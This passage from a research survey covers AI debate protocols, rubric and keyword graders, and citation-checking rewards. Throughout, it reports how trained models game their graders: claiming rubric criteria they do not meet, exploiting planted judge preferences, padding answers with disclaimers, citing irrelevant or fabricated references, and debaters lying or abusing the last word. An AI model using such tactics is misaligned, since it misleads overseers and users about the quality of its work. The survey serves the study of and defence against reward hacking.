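The check can also put honest debaters at a disadvantage. It requires a fixed text to search, and it can verify only exact wording. If the right answer depends on how a character changes over the whole story, there may be no single sentence that shows this, while a short, striking quotation may support a wrong answer. A judge that trusts marked quotations above everything else will then tend to prefer the wrong answer.

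### Fining a spurious attack

Wells and colleagues propose penalising critics for spurious critiques. In an ordinary debate, a critic facing a correct solution loses nothing by attacking it. A penalty changes this, provided the critic can concede without incurring it.

Suppose the critic earns 1 point if the judge rejects the solution, loses F points if the judge accepts the solution and dismisses the attack, and gets 0 for conceding. If an attack has probability w of succeeding, its expected score is w − F(1 − w). The attack is worth making only if w > F/(1 + F), which is the same break-even rule as for false claims.

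If spurious attacks succeed 30% of the time and real ones 60%, a fine between 0.43 and 1.5 points discourages the spurious attacks but not the real ones. A larger fine discourages both. If a trained critic becomes as convincing with spurious attacks as with real ones, no fine can discourage only the spurious ones, because the critic has learned to mislead the judge that imposes it. A fine is therefore most useful early on, while the judge can still recognise a bad objection.

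If the solver receives the points from the fine, it has a reason to call every objection spurious. In the runs with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues let the solver reply to the critic, and the solver learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations. Rewarding it for discrediting critics would encourage more of this.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* combines its penalties with a right to concede. Scores add up over the debate, so losing points on one false statement doesn't change what the next can earn. A debater caught in a lie can therefore concede and avoid further losses. If a single verdict decided the debate, the debater's best chance of winning would usually be to keep defending the lie.

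There is little evidence on how well such a rule would work. In the nearest test, a preliminary experiment, Kenton and colleagues allowed draws and found that this did no better than training without a critic. But a draw isn't the same as a concession, and they don't describe the scores they used. Their main experiment shows that telling a critic to concede has little effect if its reward favours attacking.

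### Who gets the last word?

A critic that speaks last can save its worst argument for when nobody can answer it. Wells and colleagues saw this happen and suggest that both sides make their final statements simultaneously, so that neither can wait to see the other's.

This makes the ending more equal, but it doesn't ensure that every objection gets an answer. A critic could still put a new accusation in its final statement, and the solver would see it too late to answer. To prevent this, the judge would also have to ignore any objection that first appeared at the end. But then a debater who noticed a real error late in the debate could no longer raise it.

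Simultaneous statements also suit some debates better than others. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, both debaters wrote their opening speeches without seeing each other's, which was easy because each already had an answer to defend. A critic, however, has to read a solution before attacking it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think their critic's advantage comes partly from adapting its attack to the solution. Simultaneous final statements would reduce this advantage only in later turns.

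Another option is to give the solver the last word. With the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues found that adding a reply by the solver kept the verdicts reliable for longer and raised accuracy nearly to the level the stronger judge reached with a critique alone. In one debate, the critic vaguely urged the judge to examine a calculation, the solver explained that the calculation was standard, and the judge correctly accepted the answer.

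Preliminary runs with the stronger judge showed no benefit from the extra turn, so replying seems to help mainly when the judge can't check an objection itself. The extra turn also gives the solver its own unanswered last word, and the accusations in its replies suggest that it took advantage of this.

### One refuted claim loses

The number of arguments can sway a judge that relies on its overall impression. Under Irving and colleagues' stricter rule, a debater loses as soon as its opponent refutes one of its claims. Suppose each side has room for three rebuttals, the judge makes no mistakes, and the opponent recognises every false claim. The table compares this rule with three milder ones for three kinds of debater, each making ten claims. Each of the honest debater's claims has an independent 5% chance of being false.

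| A debater loses if the opponent refutes | Ten false claims | Honest debater | One deliberate lie among nine true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim | Always loses | Loses 40% of the time | Always loses |
| Two claims | Always loses | Loses 9% of the time | Never loses |
| Three claims | Always loses | Loses 1% of the time | Never loses |
| One of three essential claims | Always loses | Loses 14% of the time | Loses if the lie is essential |

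All four rules defeat a flood of false claims, because three rebuttals are enough. Allowing one error is much fairer to honest debaters than the strictest rule, but it lets a debater tell one lie without penalty, and one lie can reverse a conclusion.

The last rule seems best, since a wrong date in a footnote shouldn't decide a debate about something else. But the judge has to know which claims are essential, and a debater who has made a false claim will insist that the conclusion never depended on it.

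Training with the strictest rule would also teach a model to leave out useful details, because an honest debater wins 86% of the time with three claims but only 60% with ten. The model could do even better with a claim too vague or obvious to refute, so the rule rewards filler as well.

The rule also lets a critic win by convincing the judge that a single true claim is false. Suppose each attack on a true claim has an independent 10% chance of fooling the judge. A critic with three rebuttals would defeat a true answer 27% of the time. Counting refuted claims protects against large numbers of unanswered assertions only if the judge can tell a refutation from a confident denial.

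### Putting a probability on every step

None of these rules helps much against obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the false step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a game in which the honest side doesn't have to find it:

1. The prover answers a question and breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true.
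3. The prover picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this for the chosen claim until a person can judge what remains.

In Barnes and Christiano's example of RSA-2048, the estimator can give a middling probability to each of the dishonest debater's two claims about prime factors, which leaves the whole argument unconvincing. The prover can win only by showing that one of these probabilities is too high or that one is too low, but it doesn't know the factors either.

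Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for this game. An honest prover can win against any estimator if it can break the problem into parts it can solve and the breakdown meets a stability condition. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation, even if the condition fails. The guarantees apply to yes-or-no questions where either answer, if correct, would have a proof that can be checked in reasonable time with the help of human judgement.

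The stability condition requires that small changes in the probabilities of the parts not greatly affect the conclusion. Suppose an honest argument needs 200 steps, all of them true, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99%. The prover can hardly show that 99% is too low, but if the steps are independent, the probability for the whole argument is only 13%. The game would then reject a correct argument because of tiny doubts about many steps.

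An argument is more stable if it rests on many independent pieces of evidence and doesn't need all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who supplies enough tests to make it likely that the code works, even if no single test is conclusive. The tests have to provide separate evidence, so quantity alone isn't enough. If eleven sources are each right 80% of the time, a majority of them is right about 99% of the time when they are independent, but only 80% of the time when ten of them copy the eleventh.

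An unreviewed post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, notes that one way of making arguments stable assumes independent evidence, which the protocol cannot verify, and argues that a prover can pass off dependent evidence as independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem implies that this should mainly make the game less useful, since the guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't require stability. An honest prover could still lose an argument it deserved to win.

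The proof has needed repair. A July 2026 revision reports an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, found and fixed by the same researchers. The error came from the definition of stability, which originally used the probability of each claim given other claims. The corrected definition uses the probability of each claim on its own.

Even the corrected theorem assumes that the players have found good strategies, with the prover settling on one and the estimator then finding a nearly ideal response to it. It doesn't show that ordinary training will lead two language models to these strategies.

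### A test that failed

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models to play this game and report that their attempts consistently failed. Training produced either strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or behaviour that conveyed no useful information. They conclude that incentives that are right in theory don't reliably produce the right behaviour in training.

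The experiment used two copies of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, one as the prover and one as the estimator. The questions were about long stories, and larger models from OpenAI and Google replaced the human judge. Training lasted up to 100 rounds. The estimator learned every round from the Brier score between its probabilities and the larger models' verdicts. The prover learned with GRPO every fifth round, so it had at most about 20 updates.

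This experiment is far from a test of the theorem. A model with 1 billion parameters may be unable to break a long story into useful claims or estimate their probabilities. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Guan and Hou argue that scale isn't the only reason for the failure, but an experiment with such small models can't establish this.

They also didn't ensure that the arguments were stable. To reflect this condition, they had the larger models check each final claim several times and took a majority vote. This makes each verdict more reliable, but the conclusion can still depend on a long chain of delicate steps. The honest prover's guarantee therefore may not have applied under either the original or the corrected definition.

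The rewards also differed from the theory. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on verdicts about individual claims, and rewarded the prover both for correct final answers and for finding bad estimates. A developer with such verdicts for every claim would need debate much less. Guan and Hou also expected any competent reader to be able to answer the questions, so flaws that neither side can find would rarely have been the main difficulty.

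The result is still a useful warning about practice. In the game, a prover has to find good ways of dividing an argument and an estimator has to put sensible numbers on every part, while each adapts to the other. Guan and Hou show that small models don't learn this from a straightforward implementation. No one has tested whether larger models would learn it with more training and stable arguments.

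## What can still be gamed when a grader looks for words or listed points?

Debate needs a second model and a judge for every answer. Checking each answer on its own for certain words or listed points takes less compute, but a model can pass this check without giving any reason to believe its answer.

### A keyword grader

Suppose a program grades answers to health questions. It gives one point for the word "study", one for "significant" and one for a year in brackets. It subtracts five points for any statement on a list of known falsehoods, which includes "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis". Someone asks whether that statement is true, and the program grades five invented answers:

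| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "There is no good evidence that it does." | 0 |
| "Knuckle cracking is a significant topic, and a study of it appeared recently (2021)." | 3 |
| "A study found significant joint damage in people who crack their knuckles (2021)." | 3 |
| "A study found no significant joint damage in people who crack their knuckles (2021)." | 3 |
| "It is a myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis." | −5 |

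The answer about a "significant topic" earns full marks without breaking any rule, but it supports no claim. It names no author or title, uses "significant" to describe the topic instead of a result, and doesn't answer the question.

A longer list could catch some of these faults, but only until the model finds ways around it. If the program bans "significant topic", the model can write "significant interest". If it requires an author's name, the model can invent one, just as invented case names can pass a format check. Adding the claim about joint damage to the list of falsehoods would catch that claim but miss many others.

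An answer that avoids the question without saying anything false will pass a check against any list of falsehoods. A list of keywords can't show whether a study bears on the claim. The two answers about joint damage contain the same keywords but report opposite results. A longer list of falsehoods also makes the program more likely to penalise a correct answer for quoting a myth in order to reject it.

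### Phrases without content

Trained metrics can behave like this program without being given any keywords. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six metrics that score how well a summary agrees with its source document. The researchers identified word pairs that were unusually common in each metric's highest-scoring summaries and used these to choose the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence just to claim success: "The summary entails information in the document."

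On their own, these phrases scored over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on the metrics SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. In one hand-picked example, MiniCheck gave 0.005 to the claim that water has a "structural memory" and 0.49 to the same claim followed by "The document discusses".

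The phrases hardly affected the scores from GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted to rate the summaries. But it sometimes relied on facts from its training instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it scored a true but unsupported summary above the supported one about 3% of the time. When the source was accurate, it scored the unsupported summary higher 0.2% of the time.

Ramprasad and Wallace edited the summaries themselves and didn't train a model on any of these metrics, so their test doesn't show how quickly a model would find the trick. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on rubrics with a language model as its judge did learn something similar. It increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could still give these answers high scores.

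*OPD Before RL* measured the effect by regrading the suspicious answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each content criterion. An answer lost credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one. This method catches empty claims of success, but it doesn't test whether the quoted text is true.

### Training on a judge with a favourite word

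*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports the experiment closest to a training run with the keyword grader. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and on health questions. One judge scored how well an answer met its rubric, and another added 0.5 points if the answer had a chosen feature, with one feature per run. The table shows the step at which the model had clearly begun to exploit the bonus and its score on a separate test in the same field.

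| Feature that earned the bonus | Instructions: step | Instructions: test score | Health: step | Health: test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3 | – | 47.4 |
| Certain words | 116 | 27.3 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Phrases of blessing | No exploit | – | 68 | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 | 460 | 36.1 |
| A set format | 301 | 27.3 | No exploit | – |

The untrained model scored 31.7 on instructions and 42.8 on health. A bonus for certain words therefore wiped out training's benefit on instructions and about two thirds of its benefit on health.

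Models found a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good answers, because ordinary training then made it more common. Keywords were also easy to produce. When asked to include them, Qwen3-4B succeeded in all 300 attempts, compared with 66% for the set format. The researchers planted the judge's preferences for these features, so the experiment shows how fast a model can exploit such a preference, but not how strong these preferences are in ordinary judges.

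### When the grader credits points that aren't there

A good rubric specifies content instead of particular words, so the grader has to interpret the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues studied how this kind of grading goes wrong by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, they used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. They checked both graders against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

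On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the grader had started to credit. The table shows the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

| Grader in training | Medical | Science |
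|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end, most of the new credit from GPT-4o-mini was for points the panel couldn't find. Training larger models didn't help, since the medical figure also rose by about 25 points for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions.

Across all four runs, there were 53,447 such errors. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model describe the reason for each one, and sorted the reasons into three groups:

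- In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. For example, a criterion might ask for a blood test and two conditions it would rule out, and the answer names only one.
- In 34.6%, the grader gave credit for implied content. It inferred a statement that the answer never made, or accepted a recommendation without the required reason.
- In 29.4%, the grader matched too loosely. The answer was on the right topic or named a related concept, but didn't make the required claim.

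GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both graders, in both fields and throughout training. The grading instructions already required the grader to reject a compound criterion if any part was missing, so strict instructions are evidently not enough.

A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is also a poor guide to how well it will resist gaming in training. On a separate set of medical answers labelled by experts, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 out of 100 for agreement with the experts and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, matching the panel models. The two graders were four points apart on that test, but their exploited errors differed sevenfold. The expert set used different questions and rubrics, though, so the two differences aren't strictly comparable.

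### Errors that cost nothing

The stronger grader more than halved the loss of overall quality from training, as rated by judges who didn't see the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the loss shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, though these judges still preferred the untrained model.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the rubrics, which mostly reward an answer for including something. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the share of these criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about correctness and things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer. The model met 25.6% of those criteria before and 60.4% after. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

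The weakest kind of criterion has the form "mentions X". An answer that mentions the dose of a drug can satisfy it even if the dose is dangerously wrong. Criteria that require only a mention of a topic made up 3.3% of the weight in these rubrics, and lists of items made up another 17.9%. About half the weight went to specific statements, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. These are harder to satisfy with a false sentence, but a correct sentence still earns its points even if the sentences around it are false.

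In the break-even rule, the penalty λ is zero for every error the rubric doesn't list. A sentence with a 10% chance of meeting a criterion is therefore worth adding, even if it is probably false.

A general criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" gives limited protection against false claims. If it is one of 20 equally weighted criteria, an answer loses a twentieth of the maximum score for its first false claim and nothing for later ones. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, criteria that required the grader to verify correctness carried 3.6% of the weight, and the untrained model already failed them about 64% of the time. Adding more errors could therefore lower the score of most answers only a little.

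The errors seem to come mainly from making more claims. Across stages of training, answers to the same question that met more of the criteria for included content also tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with meeting those criteria. This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

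### Is the list at fault, or the sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes the problem to adding up points across criteria. A reminder to drink water can earn as many points as a correct decision to send the patient to hospital, and it is much easier to produce. A model can therefore miss the decision that matters and make up the points with unrequested advice.

The paper first tested this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by only 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. A harmless paraphrase also moved the score by about one point, so the grader did not noticeably penalize either the bad test or the missing advice.

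The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with several versions of the reward. In the table, coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each case, and appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
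| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric, the paper's own method, rewrites the criteria as two to five larger requirements. A response gets credit for a requirement only if it satisfies every part and does nothing named in the requirement's "failure clause", such as delaying urgent care.

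Scoring criteria as an all-or-nothing group changes which improvements raise the score most. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the model meets two easy ones 90% of the time and the third, a difficult decision, 20% of the time, independently of each other. A small improvement in the difficult decision then raises the expected score 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43 times as much as it would under an ordinary sum. The same improvement in an easy criterion raises it only 3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.54 times as much.

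Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so adding up the criteria is clearly part of the problem. Shorter answers recovered almost none of it, which suggests that length is more a result of the problem than a cause. But even ProRubric, which still adds up the larger requirements, ended 17 points below the untrained model, and its answers were more than three times as long.

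This result doesn't rule out Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. Adding up points lets easy ones make up for a missed decision, and missing criteria let answers contain errors without losing points, so both could contribute. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten requirements, so the wording matters there as well. A language model scored both measures, so the results don't show how clinicians would rate the answers.

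### Adding negative criteria

The obvious fix is to list what an answer should avoid, as ProRubric does with its failure clauses. Before training, these clauses worked as intended. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test to an answer lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8 points, compared with 1.4 points for grouping alone.

The effect on the trained model was much smaller. Appropriateness was 36.8 with the failure clauses and 34.5 without them. That gap is no larger than the variation between training runs, so the clauses may have helped a little or not at all.

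Negative criteria also take work to write, as *Rubric Dropout* points out about RIFL, a method that adds a fixed set of criteria against known failures. Like the keyword grader's list of falsehoods, a fixed set can't penalise a failure nobody has anticipated.

### Using a stricter grader

There is better evidence for using a stronger grader, but it costs more. In *Rubric Dropout*, the stronger grader cost 20 times as much as the one used in training, so the researchers could afford it only for occasional checks.

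Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper way to decide when to stop training with a weak grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and a program calculates how much less likely the model would be to write the same text without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped shrinking around when the panel's score peaked, even though GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising. Across three model sizes, stopping at that point lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at GPT-4o-mini's highest score.

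The method can't detect faults in the rubric. In the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept shrinking until the end, even though judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model. A stricter grader has the same limitation, because it only applies the same list more accurately.

### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric gives the model a fixed target, so several systems revise the rubric during training. *DR Tulu* argues that using one general rubric for all questions encourages exploitation, and that rubrics written by a model without search can miss knowledge needed to judge a research report. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), DR Tulu keeps adding negative rules against exploits it detects during training. *AMARIS* (2026) has a language model rewrite the exact wording that the policy exploited and add a penalty, which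 increases if the same exploit has appeared before. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair defects before training starts.

Adding rules in response to exploits works only if someone notices the exploits. It should work well for self-praise or repeated disclaimers, which are easy to see, and less well for a plausible false claim that the grader also believes.

*Rubric Dropout* tests the simpler change of ignoring a random part of the rubric at each training step. Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers to questions from other benchmarks. With the full rubric, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. Late in training, the model's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria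 about structure but added little content.

Ignoring about half the criteria at each step raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Ignoring 60% of the criteria in medicine did slightly worse than using them all. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the model's answers did worse still, at 27.0%, perhaps because it concentrated the reward on the criteria the model was already exploiting.

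Repeated criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, at least one remains in 87.5% of steps. Keeping or leaving out all three together reduces this to 50%, and grouping similar criteria in this way improved the results at every model size. But leaving out criteria can't add penalties, so an error the rubric doesn't list still goes unpenalized at every step.

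Another approach combines the rubric with an independent check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes StitchCUDA, which trains models to write code and pairs rubric scores with the results of running the program. Code that meets the criteria only superficially and doesn't work gains nothing overall. For factual answers, which can't be run, a grader can open the cited sources.

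## Does checking that the source supports the claim close the gap?

Opening the cited sources catches many bad citations that a word count or a rubric would miss. It doesn't close the gap, because a claim can match its source and still be false, and accurate citations can leave out the evidence against an answer. How much a check catches also depends on what the grader looks for:

| Check | What it catches | What still passes |
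|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Invented references | Real works about something else |
| The model retrieved it | References half-remembered from training | A search result that doesn't fit the claim |
| It contains the quoted words | Invented quotations | Genuine quotations out of context |
| It supports the claim | Real but unsupportive citations | False claims from a mistaken source |
| The answer depends on it | Sources added for show | Poor sources and one-sided selection |

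### Does the source exist?

Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford course project, trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with references from memory. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly databases. The reward for an answer with N references was

R = (V − 2F)/N − 0.1u,

where V is the number of references the program found, F is the number it didn't find, and u is the share of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references got −1.

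Goyal trained the model with GRPO on 1,479 questions about Covid and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. The share of fabricated references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% at the best checkpoint, then rose to 79.7% by the end of training. The number of real references rose from 168 to 287, while the average answer gained only half a reference. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters still did better without this training, fabricating 68.5% of its references.

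The improvement is probably real but small. Goyal ran each configuration once and picked the best checkpoint using the same 40 questions behind the headline result, which slightly inflates that result.

The reward also has a flaw that training didn't expose. If a share p of the references is real, the first part of the reward is 3p − 2, so giving references scores higher than giving none only if p is above 1/3. At the best checkpoint, only 23% of the references were real and the average reward was −1.31, so the model would have scored higher by never citing anything. Training may not have led it to do so because it rarely left out references, which gave GRPO little to reinforce.

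Goyal looked for reward hacking and found no sign that the model recycled a few safe references or crammed several into one sentence. Goyal also argues that the model no longer scored well by citing little, since answers with a positive reward averaged 2.5 references before training and 7.5 afterwards. This evidence is weaker because only about 2% of the 160 answers had a positive reward, so it compares roughly three answers with four.

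Checking only that references exist lets a model score well by citing real but irrelevant papers, and Goyal's trained model did this. When Goyal asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject, but the trained model cited better-known papers about cannabidiol's effects on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Famous papers are easier to recall correctly, so the reward favours them whether or not they are relevant. Goyal acknowledges that a model could also attach real references to false statements.

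### Did the model find it?

A model that can cite only papers from its own search results can't invent a reference. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used this restriction to train Qwen3-4B to fill in missing citations. The model reads a passage from a computer-science paper with one citation removed, searches an index of scholarly papers, and selects one of the results. It has five actions in total. It earns 1 point for choosing the paper originally cited, and 0 otherwise.

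Training on 350 passages raised accuracy on 299 new ones from 49.4% to 59.8%. Most of the gain came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the search results for 68.1% of passages, up from 58.6%. When it appeared, the model chose it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. The larger Gemma 4 31B reached 72.0% accuracy without this training.

A real paper that the model retrieved can still be the wrong one to cite. One passage mentioned AdaFuse, a method for estimating body positions from several camera views. The untrained model found the right paper but chose another about a different method with the same name. The trained model chose the right paper.

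Rewarding a model for choosing the same paper as the author goes further than checking that the paper came from a search, but authors don't always cite evidence. Reviewers examined 100 of these citations and found that 68 directly supported the passage, five partly supported it, 20 gave background, six were merely related and one was unclear. A background citation can be proper, for instance when it credits the inventor of a method. But a model that copied these authors perfectly would cite direct evidence only about two thirds of the time. For 15 of the passages, the reviewers thought another paper could reasonably fit, and a model that chose it would earn nothing. Choi and colleagues leave checking for support to a later stage.

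### Does it support the claim?

*Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system that combined a check on quotations with a judgement of support. The 280-billion-parameter model answered questions using web pages from a Google search and had to quote its evidence. The software restricted quotations to text that appeared in those pages, so the model couldn't make them up. People judged whether the answers were plausible and whether the quotations supported them, and a reward model learned from their judgements.

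Raters approved of 80% of the model's answers to a set of factual questions and 67% of its answers to questions that called for longer explanations. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when the model declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest.

GopherCite also showed that an answer to one of TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions could have a supporting quotation and still be false, like the old schoolbook's claim about the Great Wall. A more accurate judge of support would approve such an answer too, because the error is in the source.

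### Does every step have support?

Some questions take several searches to answer, which allows a different shortcut. One question about Canada describes a charity, a hospital, a city of stone buildings, a bus station, a major highway and a scenic road, then asks who took over the road in the early 1970s. A model rewarded only for right answers looked up the road and correctly named the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. It never identified the city, Kingston, and guessed in its reasoning that it might be Ottawa. The shortcut worked here, but on another question the last clues might fit several answers.

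Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, propose a reward called CaRR, for citation-aware rubric rewards. A language model first breaks each question into separate clues, such as "the hospital is in the city". After the trained model answers, the grader checks each clue in three steps:

1. Does the answer name everything the clue refers to, such as the hospital and the city?
2. Do the cited pages support the clue with those names filled in?
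3. Does a chain of supported clues connect it to the final answer?

The score s is the share of clues that pass all three steps. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right answer earns

0.7 + 0.3 · s/s_max,

where s_max is the best score among the eight answers sampled for the same question. If one right answer satisfies eight of ten clues and another satisfies four, they earn 1.0 and 0.85. The best right answer can earn the full 1.0 even if it satisfies only two clues, because the formula measures it against the other samples.

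Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, with either CaRR or a reward for right answers alone. With the larger of two limits on how much text the models could process, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 8.0 points higher with CaRR for the small model and 6.0 points higher for the large one. The table gives the small model's averages for several versions of the reward.

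| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Example answers only | 30.3% |
| Then a reward for right answers only | 28.7% |
| Then CaRR | 36.6% |
| CaRR without step 1 | 34.3% |
| CaRR without step 3 | 31.9% |
| CaRR with credit for clues in wrong answers too | 27.1% |

Without the third step, the model learned to satisfy clues with people and places unrelated to its final answer. Giving wrong answers credit for their clues was worse than not checking clues at all. When few samples are right, a well-supported wrong answer can score above the group's average, and GRPO then makes that answer more likely.

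The evidence that CaRR reduces shortcuts and fabrication is less direct. Under the reward for right answers, the models eventually made fewer and fewer searches and other tool calls, while under CaRR they made more. Zhang and colleagues also examined how the large model handled questions that all three versions could solve, which had 10.1 clues on average:

| Training | Clues with every name filled in | Also supported by cited pages | Also connected to the answer |
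|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Then a reward for right answers only | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Then CaRR | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

About 29% of the clues the model filled in under the ordinary reward had no support in the pages it cited, compared with 20% under CaRR. These figures are the experiment's closest measure of fabrication, though some of the unsupported statements may have been true. The comparison also uses the same kind of score that CaRR rewards, so some improvement is unsurprising. Even with CaRR, only about half the clues passed all three steps.

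The second step also has a gap, because the judge receives the text from all the cited pages together. A sentence can carry the wrong citation and still pass if another cited page supports it, so citing more pages makes it easier to pass. Zhang and colleagues count only the first 20 or so addresses for this reason, but the models cited about four pages on average and could cite many more before reaching the limit. In a human check of ten answers, the judge was right about support 95.1% of the time.

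### Does the answer depend on the source?

A model can settle on an answer first and then look for pages to cite. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader version of this problem, called tool-call hacking, in which a model earns a high reward for well-formed searches and right answers even though its reasoning doesn't depend on what the searches return.

Ma and colleagues demonstrate this by replacing the text of a search result with the single word "content". An agent trained only on format and right answers still wrote that it had found the information and would move on. The agent trained with their method reported that it had found nothing relevant and would try another tool. They say this difference was consistent, but they give only one example and no rate.

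They also treat heavy use of one tool as a sign of the problem. When they gave the ordinary agent more tools and retrained it, 94.6% of its calls were web searches and only 3.2% opened a page. This is weaker evidence, since an agent that only searches may still read the search results carefully.

Their method makes the model state after each search whether the results helped and, if so, which documents it used. During training, a program then tampers with the results at one randomly chosen step:

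- If the model said yes, the program replaces the documents it cited with text on another topic. The reward is the drop in the model's probability of saying yes.
- If the model said no, the program replaces one document with invented text that looks relevant. The reward is the rise in that probability.

If the model's probability of saying yes falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the evidence is removed, the model earns 0.7 for this part of the reward. If the probability stays at 0.9, the model earns nothing for this part. The full reward also covers valid document labels, a judge's rating of whether the evidence supports the answer, and correctness. Support counts for more early in training, and correctness counts for more later.

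On seven sets of questions, the trained 7-billion-parameter model was 7.2 points more accurate on average than the ordinary agent with the same tools. Some of this gain may come from the first stage of training, in which the model copied example runs by GPT-5. That stage alone produced much worse results, but it may have given the later training a better start.

Ma and colleagues report their ablations as learning curves. Tampering with two steps instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result. Keeping the weights on support and correctness fixed slowed learning and lowered the best performance reached. Removing the reward for support made training unstable and often caused it to collapse late in the run. These results suggest that the components help with accuracy, but they don't show how much more the final answers came to depend on the evidence.

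The tampering test also doesn't fully measure whether the model's answer depends on the source. It compares relevant text with irrelevant text and checks whether the model calls the results helpful. A model could pass by recognising the topic and then answer from memory. Because the planted text only has to look relevant, the model earns a reward for calling an invented document helpful.

A more direct test would change a fact in the source. Suppose a page gives 1912 as the year a bridge opened, and a program changes this to 1921. If the model still answers 1912, its answer didn't come from the page. But a model that learned the correct date in training should reject the altered one, so rewarding it for changing its answer would train it to accept whatever is in a source. The test works best for facts that the model couldn't have learned in training.

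### When should searching earn a reward?

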